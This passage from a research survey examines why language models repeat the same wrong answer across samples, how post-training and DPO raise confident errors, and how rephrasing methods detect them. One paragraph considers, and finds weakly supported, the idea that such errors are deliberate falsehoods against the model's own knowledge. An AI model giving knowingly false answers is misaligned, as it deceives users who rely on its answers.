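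### Why agreement tracks accuracy on average

Agreement can still help identify correct answers. In the invented example, unanimous answers were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the most common answers to the other questions. Agreement is informative whenever true answers are stable more often than false ones, which depends on the model and the questions.

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They collected 30 answers to each question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and graded every answer. In most of the tests, they measured the similarity of two answers by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words the answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. They then compared the similarities of correct and wrong answers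 to the same question in three ways.

| Version of the hypothesis | Correct answers are more similar to... | ...than wrong answers are to... | Do questions with only wrong answers count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Any | all the other answers | all the other answers | Yes |
| Sim-Correct | other correct answers | correct answers | No |
| Sim-Separate | other correct answers | other wrong answers | Yes |

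Only Sim-Any can be used directly to score a new answer, because the other two require knowing which answers are correct.

To test each version, they randomly divided a dataset's questions into groups and pooled the similarities within each group. They then used a one-sided t-test to check whether the average similarity was significantly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and counted the share of groups that passed at the 5 percent level. They repeated this ten times with new random groups.

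Correct answers had a higher average similarity to the other answers in all three versions and on all eight datasets, which covered question answering, summarization and translating questions into database queries. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the difference was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that agreement and accuracy are correlated, at least for the models tested, which included Granite 13B, LLaMA 2 70B and others now several generations old.

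The evidence is weaker for single questions, where a user needs it. On Natural Questions, groups had to contain five or six questions on average for 60 percent of them to pass. Xiao and colleagues point out that a single question may not provide enough data for the test. The pairs of answers are also not independent, because each answer appears in 29 pairs, so the t-test probably overstates the certainty of the results.

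Repeated errors can be present even when all three versions hold. The Sim-Correct version, which had the largest difference, excludes a question whose 30 answers are all wrong, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The other two versions include it, but its effect on the average can be too small to change the result. Suppose correct answers have an average similarity of 0.9, while 90 percent of wrong answers have 0.3 and the other 10 percent have 1. The average for wrong answers is then 0.37, well below 0.9, so the hypothesis holds even though a tenth of the wrong answers have a higher similarity than the average correct answer.

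On two of the database-query datasets, Xiao and colleagues also found that the hypothesis held less strongly for a Deepseek model they had fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the task) than for a Codellama model they had not. They suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning. If so, training a model for a task could make its remaining errors harder to detect by agreement. But these are two different models, so something other than fine-tuning could explain the result.

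They went on to use similarity as a confidence score. With Granite 13B, the arithmetic mean of an answer's similarities to the others, essentially the degree measure, had an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 for average token probability. The geometric and harmonic means raised the CoQA result to 0.85 but made no difference on TriviaQA. These means fall further than the arithmetic mean when a single answer dissents. With nine similarities of 1 and one of 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.91, the geometric mean 0.79 and the harmonic mean 0.53. But when all the answers agree, every similarity is 1, and so are all three means.

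### Answer frequency in SimpleQA

An earlier OpenAI test compared agreement with accuracy more directly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. The people who wrote the questions kept one only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

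To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and took the most frequent answer. They sorted the questions into 30 bins by that answer's frequency and compared frequency with accuracy in each bin. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared 80 times out of 100 was right about 80 percent of the time.

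If frequency matched accuracy exactly, an answer that appeared 100 times out of 100 would always be right. A rough match leaves room for repeated errors. With 30 bins of about 144 questions each, 95 percent accuracy in the top bin would look close to perfect on a graph, but the bin would still contain about seven wrong answers that the model gave every time or nearly every time. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by their exact text, which understates the frequency of any answer the model phrases in several ways. Merging the phrasings would move some wrong answers into higher bins, as well as some right ones. The result is from 2024, and frequency roughly matched accuracy for only one of the models.

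### What the samples have in common

Averaging many measurements removes errors that differ from one measurement to the next, but not errors they all share. Ten samples from one model differ only in their random draws. They share the prompt, training data and weights, so a mistake from any of these can appear in all ten.

When a system answers by majority vote, drawing more samples can even make it less accurate, because the model's most probable answer becomes more likely to win, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6. A single sample is right 40 percent of the time, but the majority of 25 samples is right only about 15 percent of the time.

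Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, report that sampling several answers and combining them amplifies errors that arise from where information is located in a long prompt. The model generates every sample from the same prompt, with the information in the same place, so resampling can't remove the bias.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports a related result about a different kind of consistency from agreement between samples. It compares ten frontier models on whether each applies a concept in the same way when it writes a text and when it later evaluates that text. The more consistent models were also more vulnerable to mistakes in a clinical test that physicians had validated, though a correlation across ten models could have many causes.

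### How close existing methods are to the limit

If agreement contains only limited information about truth, a better formula for measuring agreement can help only to a limited extent. Xue and colleagues estimated this limit by training a model to find the best formula. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1, computed the entailment matrix, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer under test was right. They then trained a graph convolutional network, a neural network that treats the answers as connected nodes, to predict GPT-4's judgment from the matrix alone.

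The network had an advantage over the ordinary methods because it learned from answers already marked right or wrong. But the best existing method came close to it every time, across two datasets (SQuAD and TriviaQA) and three target models from the Llama and Mixtral families. The best method varied, though the average distance between answers, kernel language entropy and the eigenvalue measure were usually among the strongest. This fits the results of Wang and Zhang, whose nine sampling methods differed by little more than two points on average.

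The network's performance is only an estimate of the limit. The true limit could be higher, since a larger network or more training data might have produced a better function. But the same kind of network did clearly better when Xue and colleagues also gave it comparisons with a second model's answers, which suggests that the matrix limited its performance more than its design did. Finding the best existing method also requires testing them all on graded answers, so a user without graded answers may choose a worse one.

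Training can't overcome the problem with unanimous answers either. At best, a function of the matrix returns the probability that an answer is correct given that matrix. In the invented example, that probability is 60/68, or 0.88, for every unanimous answer, so a perfectly trained network would give 0.88 to both "iron" and "aluminum". This score is well calibrated, unlike a score of 1, but it still ranks the two answers as equal.

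## How common are repeated errors, what causes them, and which detectors miss them?

A count of repeated errors depends on how many samples have to agree and on what counts as agreement. Tan and colleagues start with the greedy answer, the one a model gives at temperature zero. They then draw *k* samples at a higher temperature, and count the greedy answer as a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all the samples have the same meaning:

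$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_k \equiv r_{\text{greedy}}$$

They used 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and compared their meanings with the two-way entailment rule of Kuhn and colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B graded the greedy answers against reference answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one disagreement.

The two-way rule can leave an error out of the count when one sample adds a detail, and the low temperature can add errors to the count that would vary at a temperature of 1.

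### Repeated errors by model size

Tan and colleagues ran this test on nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. These are the counts for TriviaQA, with the last column calculated from the other two:

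| Model | Repeated errors | Other errors | Repeated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
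| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

"Stable or increasing" slightly overstates the trend in this table. Repeated errors rise steeply with size among the smallest models, probably because these models' answers vary so much that few are unanimous, whether right or wrong. From Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model, repeated errors fall by 21 percent, but other errors fall by 54 percent. The Qwen trend is unclear because the paper gives 6,531 repeated errors for Qwen2.5-7B in one place and 4,638 in another. The count barely changes from 7 to 72 billion parameters if the lower number is right, but falls by a quarter if the higher one is.

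The share of errors that repeat shows a clearer trend, rising with model size in both families. This lowers the highest AUROC that agreement can reach, derived earlier as 1 − *s*/2, from 0.98 for the smallest Llama model to 0.84 for the largest.

A larger model gets more questions right, so its error rate among unanimous answers could be lower than a smaller model's even if both make the same number of repeated errors. Whether it is lower depends on how many correct answers are also unanimous, which Tan and colleagues do not report. Both model families date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for current models.

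### How four kinds of detector compare

To find out which detectors miss repeated errors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets per dataset for each of four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B). The two sets matched in their number of correct answers and their number of wrong answers. In one set, all the wrong answers were repeated errors, and in the other they all varied.

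Semantic entropy used ten samples. The token-probability score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The self-evaluation score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. The internal probe was a small neural network trained to recognize errors from the model's internal states. The table gives the AUROC range over the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the average drop.

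| Detector | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on other errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.19 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.12 |
| Internal probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.14 |
| Internal probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.10 |

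The drop is largest for semantic entropy but least informative, because it partly results from how the errors were selected. Tan and colleagues chose the errors in the first set because their samples agreed. Every error in the second set has at least one sample that disagrees, which makes those errors easier for semantic entropy to detect. Neither number shows how well semantic entropy performs on an ordinary mix of errors.

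AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so one can estimate it for an ordinary mix of errors from the scores on each type. Semantic entropy averages 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on the others. If a fifth of all errors are repeated, its overall AUROC is 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80, which is close to the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for their own test. A detector can therefore have a respectable average and still do no better than chance on one error in five.

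The drop for token probability also comes partly from how the errors were selected. An answer appears in all 15 samples because its tokens have high probabilities, so repeated errors tend to score well on token probability.

Self-evaluation and the internal probe don't measure agreement directly, so the drops in their scores are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect. Self-evaluation averaged 0.66 on repeated errors, which is better than chance but too weak to rely on. The probe averaged 0.81 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, so the internal states must contain some information about truth that the samples lack.

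Even the probe's result was obtained under favourable conditions, because its training data included repeated errors labelled as wrong. When the training data came from the other dataset, the average fell to 0.75. The probe may rely partly on signs of how settled the model's answer is, which would mislead it on the same questions that mislead semantic entropy. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) also concluded that techniques for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false output) measure consistency rather than correctness.

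### Confident errors before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training causes many of the errors that models make with high confidence.

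They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions. Of these, 9,758 came from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Each model answered at temperature zero, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's *T* tokens:

$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

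They call a wrong answer confident if this mean is at least 0.95. A confident error is not necessarily a repeated one. If an answer's three tokens each have a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.86, so ten samples at a temperature of 1 would all reproduce its wording only about 21 percent of the time.

The last two columns of this table, calculated from the counts in the paper, give the share of confident answers that were wrong.

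| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Ratio | Wrong share, base | Wrong share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The ratios of 10 to 35 overstate the change for someone who acts only on confident answers, because tuning also increased the number of confident answers that were correct, from 2,378 to 4,133 in Mistral-7B. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure, and it rose by a factor of three to ten. At a threshold of 0.95, about 3% of confident answers were wrong before tuning, compared with 10% to 26% afterwards.

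The exact numbers warrant caution because the models are small (7 to 14 billion parameters) and a program graded their answers. The program matched answers against lists of accepted names, so it could reject a correct answer in an unusual form. This probably had little effect on the count of confident errors, since two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493, but they didn't check answers that the program marked correct.

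A bigger concern is that the paper's tables disagree. The tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 confident errors in the main comparison but 924 in two other tables, where its base model has 92 instead of 50. That would reduce the ratio of tuned to base errors from 35 to ten. Accuracy falls after tuning in all five pairs in the main comparison, but rises in the breakdown by dataset. Throughout, tuned models make at least ten times as many confident errors as their base models when given their usual prompt format, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

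### Do confident errors repeat?

To test whether these errors were stable, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4 percent of Mistral's errors and 72.3 percent of Qwen's persisted. According to the main text, the 68.4 percent are errors for which all the resampled answers named the same false entity. One passage in the appendix instead describes the percentages as shares of the generated answers, which would be a weaker result.

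Persistence depended heavily on temperature. For Mistral, it fell from 82.6 percent at a temperature of 0.5 to 44.1 percent at 1. But the correct answer appeared in only 7.1 percent of cases at 0.7 and 12.4 percent at 1, so most of the new answers were wrong in some other way.

If the 68.4 percent is a share of errors, confident errors that repeat make up about 7 percent of Mistral's wrong answers and about 9 percent of Qwen's. Tan and colleagues found roughly 20 percent for models of similar size, but they sampled at a lower temperature and also counted repeated errors with a token probability below 0.95, so the two results are compatible.

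Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. They give these numbers only in the text and don't say which answers they cover. The 0.51 more likely applies to confident answers. It is unlikely to describe all the answers of a typical tuned model, because Wang and Zhang's average for semantic entropy was 76.1 percent on models that included GPT-5-mini, which has also been through post-training. In a separate test on 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers per model, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. As with Tan and colleagues' test sets, choosing only confident answers removes much of the variation that agreement could have measured.

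Token probabilities still contained some information about those answers. The entropy of the model's final token distribution reached 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen, but its practical value was modest. Discarding the least certain fifth of the confident answers raised accuracy from 74.6 to 77.7 percent for Mistral and from 73.8 to 79.3 percent for Qwen.

Huang and colleagues also tried withholding an answer when fewer than three of five samples agreed. Across four tuned models, this removed between 1.5 and 6.3 percent of the confident errors. Part of that reduction was an artifact, because generating the greedy answer again as a control also removed between 0.5 and 3.7 percent.

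### Which part of post-training is responsible

Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. The template could make a model answer more confidently, so Huang and colleagues also tested the tuned models without it.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
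| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, 51 percent of the increase in confident errors remains for Mistral, 34 percent for Qwen and only 15 percent for Llama, so their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase holds only for Mistral. The comparison is also imperfect, because the prompt for the base models included two worked examples and the bare prompt, as printed, had none. Still, a template affects a model strongly because the model was trained with it, so the whole increase can reasonably count as an effect of post-training.

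Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published the model after each stage of training. Its answers hardly changed in length between stages, so differences in length can't explain the result.

| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4.1% |
| After training on example answers | 258 | 8.1% |
| After preference training | 621 | 11.6% |
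| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 852 | 13.5% |

In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, the number of confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after training on example answers, then to 655 in the third model. The drop to 13 seems to come from how confidence was measured. The model trained on example answers replied in full sentences, and ordinary words with many alternatives lowered its average token probability. With a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, it made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

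The preference training in both series was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers where people or another model preferred one to the other. Let Δ measure how far training has increased the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss that training tries to reduce, and its slope, are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

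where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even when the model has no information about which answer is true. Huang and colleagues argue that this drives probabilities towards 1 on facts the model never learned. The argument gives the direction but not the speed. When βΔ reaches 5, the slope is only about 1 percent as steep as at the start, so the pressure can be too weak to matter in a normal training run.

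Their experiment fits this. They trained Mistral-7B on preference pairs with ordinary DPO and with a version that caps βΔ. After one pass through the data, the capped version made 1,591 confident errors, 2.4 percent fewer than the 1,630 made by the ordinary version. After eight passes, it made 1,559, which was 35 percent fewer than the ordinary version's 2,409. Only the loss differed between the two versions, so this is good evidence that the loss affects the number of confident errors. But the effect was small after one pass, which is all they used in their other tests.

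### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it gets right in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly every time, then put a short introduction before each question. They used two versions of the introduction. One imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and the other, which contained spelling mistakes, described two students taking a test.

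Some of the answers became wrong, and Simhi and colleagues used three measures to see how many of these errors were confident: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors in a balanced sample. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors were on the confident side of the threshold. Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, or slightly more confident.

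A later study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with more natural prompts. It has the same lead author and largely the same procedure, so it extends the first result but does not independently confirm it. The models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A base model counted as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled. The base models met this standard on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and one-third of those in Natural Questions.

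With the new prompts, the models got 4 to 14 percent of these known questions wrong. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause an error. Llama-3.1-8B originally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when instructed to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors on known questions were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Measured by semantic entropy, the share for the base Mistral-7B was 11 percent on TriviaQA and 20 percent on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by the model's error rates with realistic prompts gives confident errors on roughly 0.6 and 1.8 percent of the questions it could otherwise answer. These rates are low, but a system that accepts low-entropy answers would accept most of these errors.

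A model could give the right answer six times from a shallow association with the wording, so calling this "knowledge" needs some justification. Simhi and colleagues tested their classification with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal states to push it towards truthful answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should work only if the model already has the information. It corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 percent on questions the model had always got wrong. This supports the distinction on average, although steering failed on most errors of both kinds.

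The confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. In one comparison, using Mistral on Natural Questions, 41 percent of all the confident errors (measured by token probability) made under either of two prompts appeared under both, compared with 14 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. More than half of the confident errors appeared under only one prompt.

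Neither study covers a model that answers aluminum whenever someone asks directly for the lightest structural metal. The model would fail the knowledge test on that question, and Simhi and colleagues deliberately left confident errors of that kind for later work.

### How strong the evidence is for each cause

There is better evidence for why a model gives the same false answer every time than for why it favours that particular answer.

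Post-training is the best-supported explanation of why answers become so stable. Confident errors changed with the training both in the comparison of stages and when the DPO loss was changed. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern with different prompts. About 20 percent of the base Mistral-7B's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the tuned version's had one of at least 0.9. But post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the base models also made some confident errors. None of these experiments included a large commercial model.

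A model may favour a particular false answer because it confuses related concepts. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that says a new moon occurs when the earth is between the moon and the sun, which is actually when a full moon occurs. Huang and colleagues sorted the confident errors in their sample of 500 and found that 44 percent named something closely related to the correct answer, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. Another 32 percent named a more typical or prominent example, such as Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, instead of Regina, the capital. Most of the rest confused people from the same period. These categories describe the errors well but don't show what caused them.

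Some of the models' token probabilities also fit this explanation. On confident TriviaQA errors, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, the median rank was 16 for Qwen and 42 for Mistral. The correct answer was often a strong candidate on well-known questions, but the models may never have learned the answers to obscure ones.

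The evidence that widespread misconceptions cause repeated errors is weaker. Tan and colleagues support the aluminum example with an article that calls aluminum the lightest structural metal. They also cite a blog post, but quote only its title, which compares aluminum with magnesium and doesn't say which is lighter. They acknowledge that settling the cause would require the full training data. Different models also share relatively few of their repeated errors, which would be surprising if most of those errors came from misconceptions that are common across the internet. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Its opening example, though, is an unstable error rather than a repeated one, with three different wrong dates in three attempts.

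In long answers, an earlier mistake can also cause repeated errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims written by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unsupported claims that directly followed another one had 28 to 34 percent lower entropy than the first in the run. This is probably because the first false claim becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. For example, if a biography has already given someone the wrong profession, the model may invent the same awards in most samples.

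Deliberate falsehood is the proposed cause with the weakest support. *HACK* calls an answer "dishonest" if it doesn't match the model's internal knowledge. A model that had learned to mislead would meet this definition, but so would one that failed to retrieve a fact after a change of prompt. The experiments did not test whether the errors had a purpose, and they did not reward the models for false answers.

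## Does rephrasing the question expose a repeated error?

Samples drawn from one prompt share any mistake that the wording of that prompt causes. Simhi and colleagues found that a few extra sentences before a question could make a model wrong about something it otherwise always got right. Conversely, a model that gives the same false answer in every sample may give a different one when the question is reworded. A detector can therefore collect answers to several versions of a question and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

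Suppose a model answers "aluminum" with a probability of 0.999 to one version of the question about structural metals and 0.4 to another. Resampling the first version will almost never produce a different answer, but three samples of the second will include at least one different answer 94 percent of the time. If the model answers "aluminum" to every version, rephrasing reveals no more than resampling does.

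### Rewriting the prompt

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, change the prompt in three ways. They have a language model paraphrase it, add characters that don't affect the meaning (such as line breaks or extra question marks), or replace the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, with a similar one. They can also change the temperature. If *y*<sub>0</sub> is the answer to the original prompt *x*<sub>0</sub>, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the answer to the rewrite *x*<sub>i</sub>, the confidence in *y*<sub>0</sub> is

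$$C(x_0, y_0) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0, x_i)\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(x_0, x_i)}$$

where *s* measures how similar two texts are. This is the average agreement with the original answer, with more weight on rewrites that stay close to the original wording.

In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, and it gave the wrong answer, "No", a probability of 92 percent. Resampling would mostly repeat that answer, but four paraphrases of the question produced two "Yes" and two "No" answers, which lowered the confidence to 50 percent.

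The weights reduce the effect of bad paraphrases. If the answers to three rewrites with a similarity of 0.9 match the original answer and the answer to a fourth with a similarity of 0.3 does not, the confidence is 0.9 instead of the unweighted 0.75. But the weights also reduce the influence of a rewrite that asks the question in a new way, which may be the one most likely to expose a repeated error.

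Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ halved the expected calibration error on average across five models from the GPT and PaLM families. This is weak evidence that rephrasing exposes repeated errors, because the models were overconfident and almost anything that lowered their scores would have improved calibration. Raising the temperature improved calibration too, and the tuned version of SPUQ often combined a higher temperature with paraphrasing. SPUQ's scores also had the highest correlation with accuracy in most cases, which is better evidence. On a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't accept a custom temperature, SPUQ can only change the prompt.

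### Comparing questions together with their answers

Rephrasing a question can reverse the meaning of "yes" and "no". "Is 3691 a prime number?" and "Does 3691 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" have opposite answers, so a program that compared only the answers would wrongly find a contradiction. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by comparing whole question-answer pairs.

Their method first has a language model write ten equivalent questions. A second prompt checks each one against the original and removes any with a different meaning. The target model then answers the remaining questions, and another prompt checks whether each new pair means the same as the original pair. The score is the share of pairs that do not. (The full method also questions a second model, but the results below use only the target model.)

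In their own example, GPT-3.5 kept answering that 3691 was not prime, once because it was "divisible by 7 and 13" and once because it was divisible by 7 and 19. The number is prime, and the model answered correctly for all three rephrased versions of the question that they print.

The test set had 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. When every answer under test was wrong, resampling detected 48.2 percent of the errors about primes and rephrasing detected 93.2 percent. Even if resampling also missed all of the 6.8 percent that rephrasing missed, rephrasing caught at least 87 percent of the errors that resampling missed. On the senator questions, resampling detected 29.6 percent of the errors and rephrasing detected 97.0 percent.

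These results are less impressive than they look because the correct answer was always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators. A model that answered "yes" to every rephrased question, whether or not the number was prime, would have detected every error in the prime set. The test can't rule this out because it included no composite numbers.

The open-ended questions are a fairer test. On 250 examples from each dataset, rephrasing raised the AUROC from 74.2 to 81.3 percent on HotpotQA and from 70.5 to 77.2 percent on Natural Questions. The gain is useful, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of it came from repeated errors.

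### Letting copies of the model discuss their answers

DiverseAgentEntropy uses rewrites that differ more from the original question. In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025) include both paraphrases and questions that cover other aspects of the subject but require the same knowledge. They send each question to a separate copy of the target model, which they call an agent.

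After answering its own question, each agent answers the original one. In every round, an agent sees the question and latest response of another agent that disagrees with it, then keeps or revises its own answer. The discussion ends when all the agents agree, when each has kept its answer for two rounds, or after a maximum number of rounds.

An agent that often changes its answer gets less weight. If there were *R* rounds and agent *j* changed its answer in *r*<sub>j</sub> of them, its weight and the probability of an answer *z* are

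$$w_j = \frac{R - r_j + 1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R - r_i + 1)}, \qquad p(z) = \sum_{j \,:\, A_j = z} w_j$$

where *A*<sub>j</sub> is the agent's final answer. The uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities.

Suppose five agents discuss the lightest structural metal for four rounds. Two say magnesium throughout, two switch once from aluminum to magnesium, and the fifth changes its answer three times and ends on aluminum. Before normalization, their weights are 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2. Magnesium gets 18/20 of the total weight, or 0.9, and the entropy is 0.33. With equal weights, magnesium would get 0.8 and the entropy would be 0.50.

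The low entropy here applies to magnesium, the answer the agents reached, not to the model's original answer. A system that has already shown the user "aluminum" should check that answer's probability, which is 0.1, because the low entropy alone would make the answer look reliable.

Feng and colleagues prove that with enough agents and rounds, the weighted answers converge to what they call the model's true distribution. The proof assumes that the model knows the answer and that discussion brings the agents closer to it on average, apart from a limited number of bad rounds, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned that aluminum is lightest. In a sample of 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer, the agents ended in disagreement on 36 percent and settled on "I don't know" on 54 percent. They agreed on a wrong answer on the remaining 10 percent, and those five answers would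 pass as confident.

The method had a higher AUROC than consistency-based methods, by 3.8 percent on PopQA, 5.2 percent on TruthfulQA and 7.5 percent on FreshQA. But it requires a lot of computation, since every agent may have to answer again in every round.

### Adding earlier answers to the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced iterative prompting, which keeps the question as it is but adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and measures how much they influence the next one. The method assumes ground-truth independence, meaning that the true distribution of answers doesn't depend on earlier answers. Under this assumption, if the model's next answer does depend on them, that dependence must come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

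The published estimator uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, so someone who sees only text would have to approximate them by counting samples. But even exact probabilities would not expose a perfectly repeated error. The method measures dependence by mutual information, which can't exceed the entropy of the first answer:

$$I(Y_1; Y_2) \leq H(Y_1)$$

If the first answer is always "aluminum", its entropy is 0, and so is the mutual information. "Aluminum" is then the only earlier answer that enters the prompt, so the model never has to respond to a different one.

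### Three ways to ask about magnesium

Whether rephrasing the question about structural metals exposes the error depends on why the model answers "aluminum". The table gives three possible rewrites as illustrations, not experimental results.

| Type of rewrite | Question | What would expose the error | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | What is the lightest metal in common structural use? | The model names magnesium | The wording still links "lightest" and "structural" to aluminum |
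| Reversed question | Is any widely used structural metal lighter than aluminum? | The model says yes | The model may simply defend the usual answer |
| Question about density | What are the densities of the widely used structural metals? | The model gives a lower density for magnesium | The model may leave out magnesium or have learned a wrong density |

Paraphrasing is the safest way to rewrite a question but probably the weakest test. It could expose an error that depends on a detail of the original wording, as with the number 3691. But if the model strongly associates aluminum with light structures, a paraphrase will probably trigger that association again.

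The reversed question makes the model consider alternatives, but its wording can mislead the model. "Which widely used structural metal is lighter than aluminum?" implies that there is one. If the model had correctly answered magnesium, a similar question about magnesium could lead it to name some other metal, and the system would then flag the correct answer.

The density question seems the most promising, because a model can correctly give the densities of aluminum (about 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre) and magnesium (about 1.7) without using those numbers when asked for the lightest metal. But the reply is a list of numbers, which a program can't directly compare with "aluminum", so SPUQ's text similarity would be nearly meaningless. DiverseAgentEntropy handles this better, because the agent answers the original question again with the densities already in its conversation.

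None of the three will work if the model has consistently learned the wrong fact.

### How many wrong answers can a new prompt correct?

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues separated wrong answers that some change of prompt or settings corrects from those that stay wrong under every variation tested. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They tried each question under 450 combinations of 30 paraphrases, three instructions to answer briefly and five decoding settings (ways of choosing tokens, including different temperatures). They then repeated the test with a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

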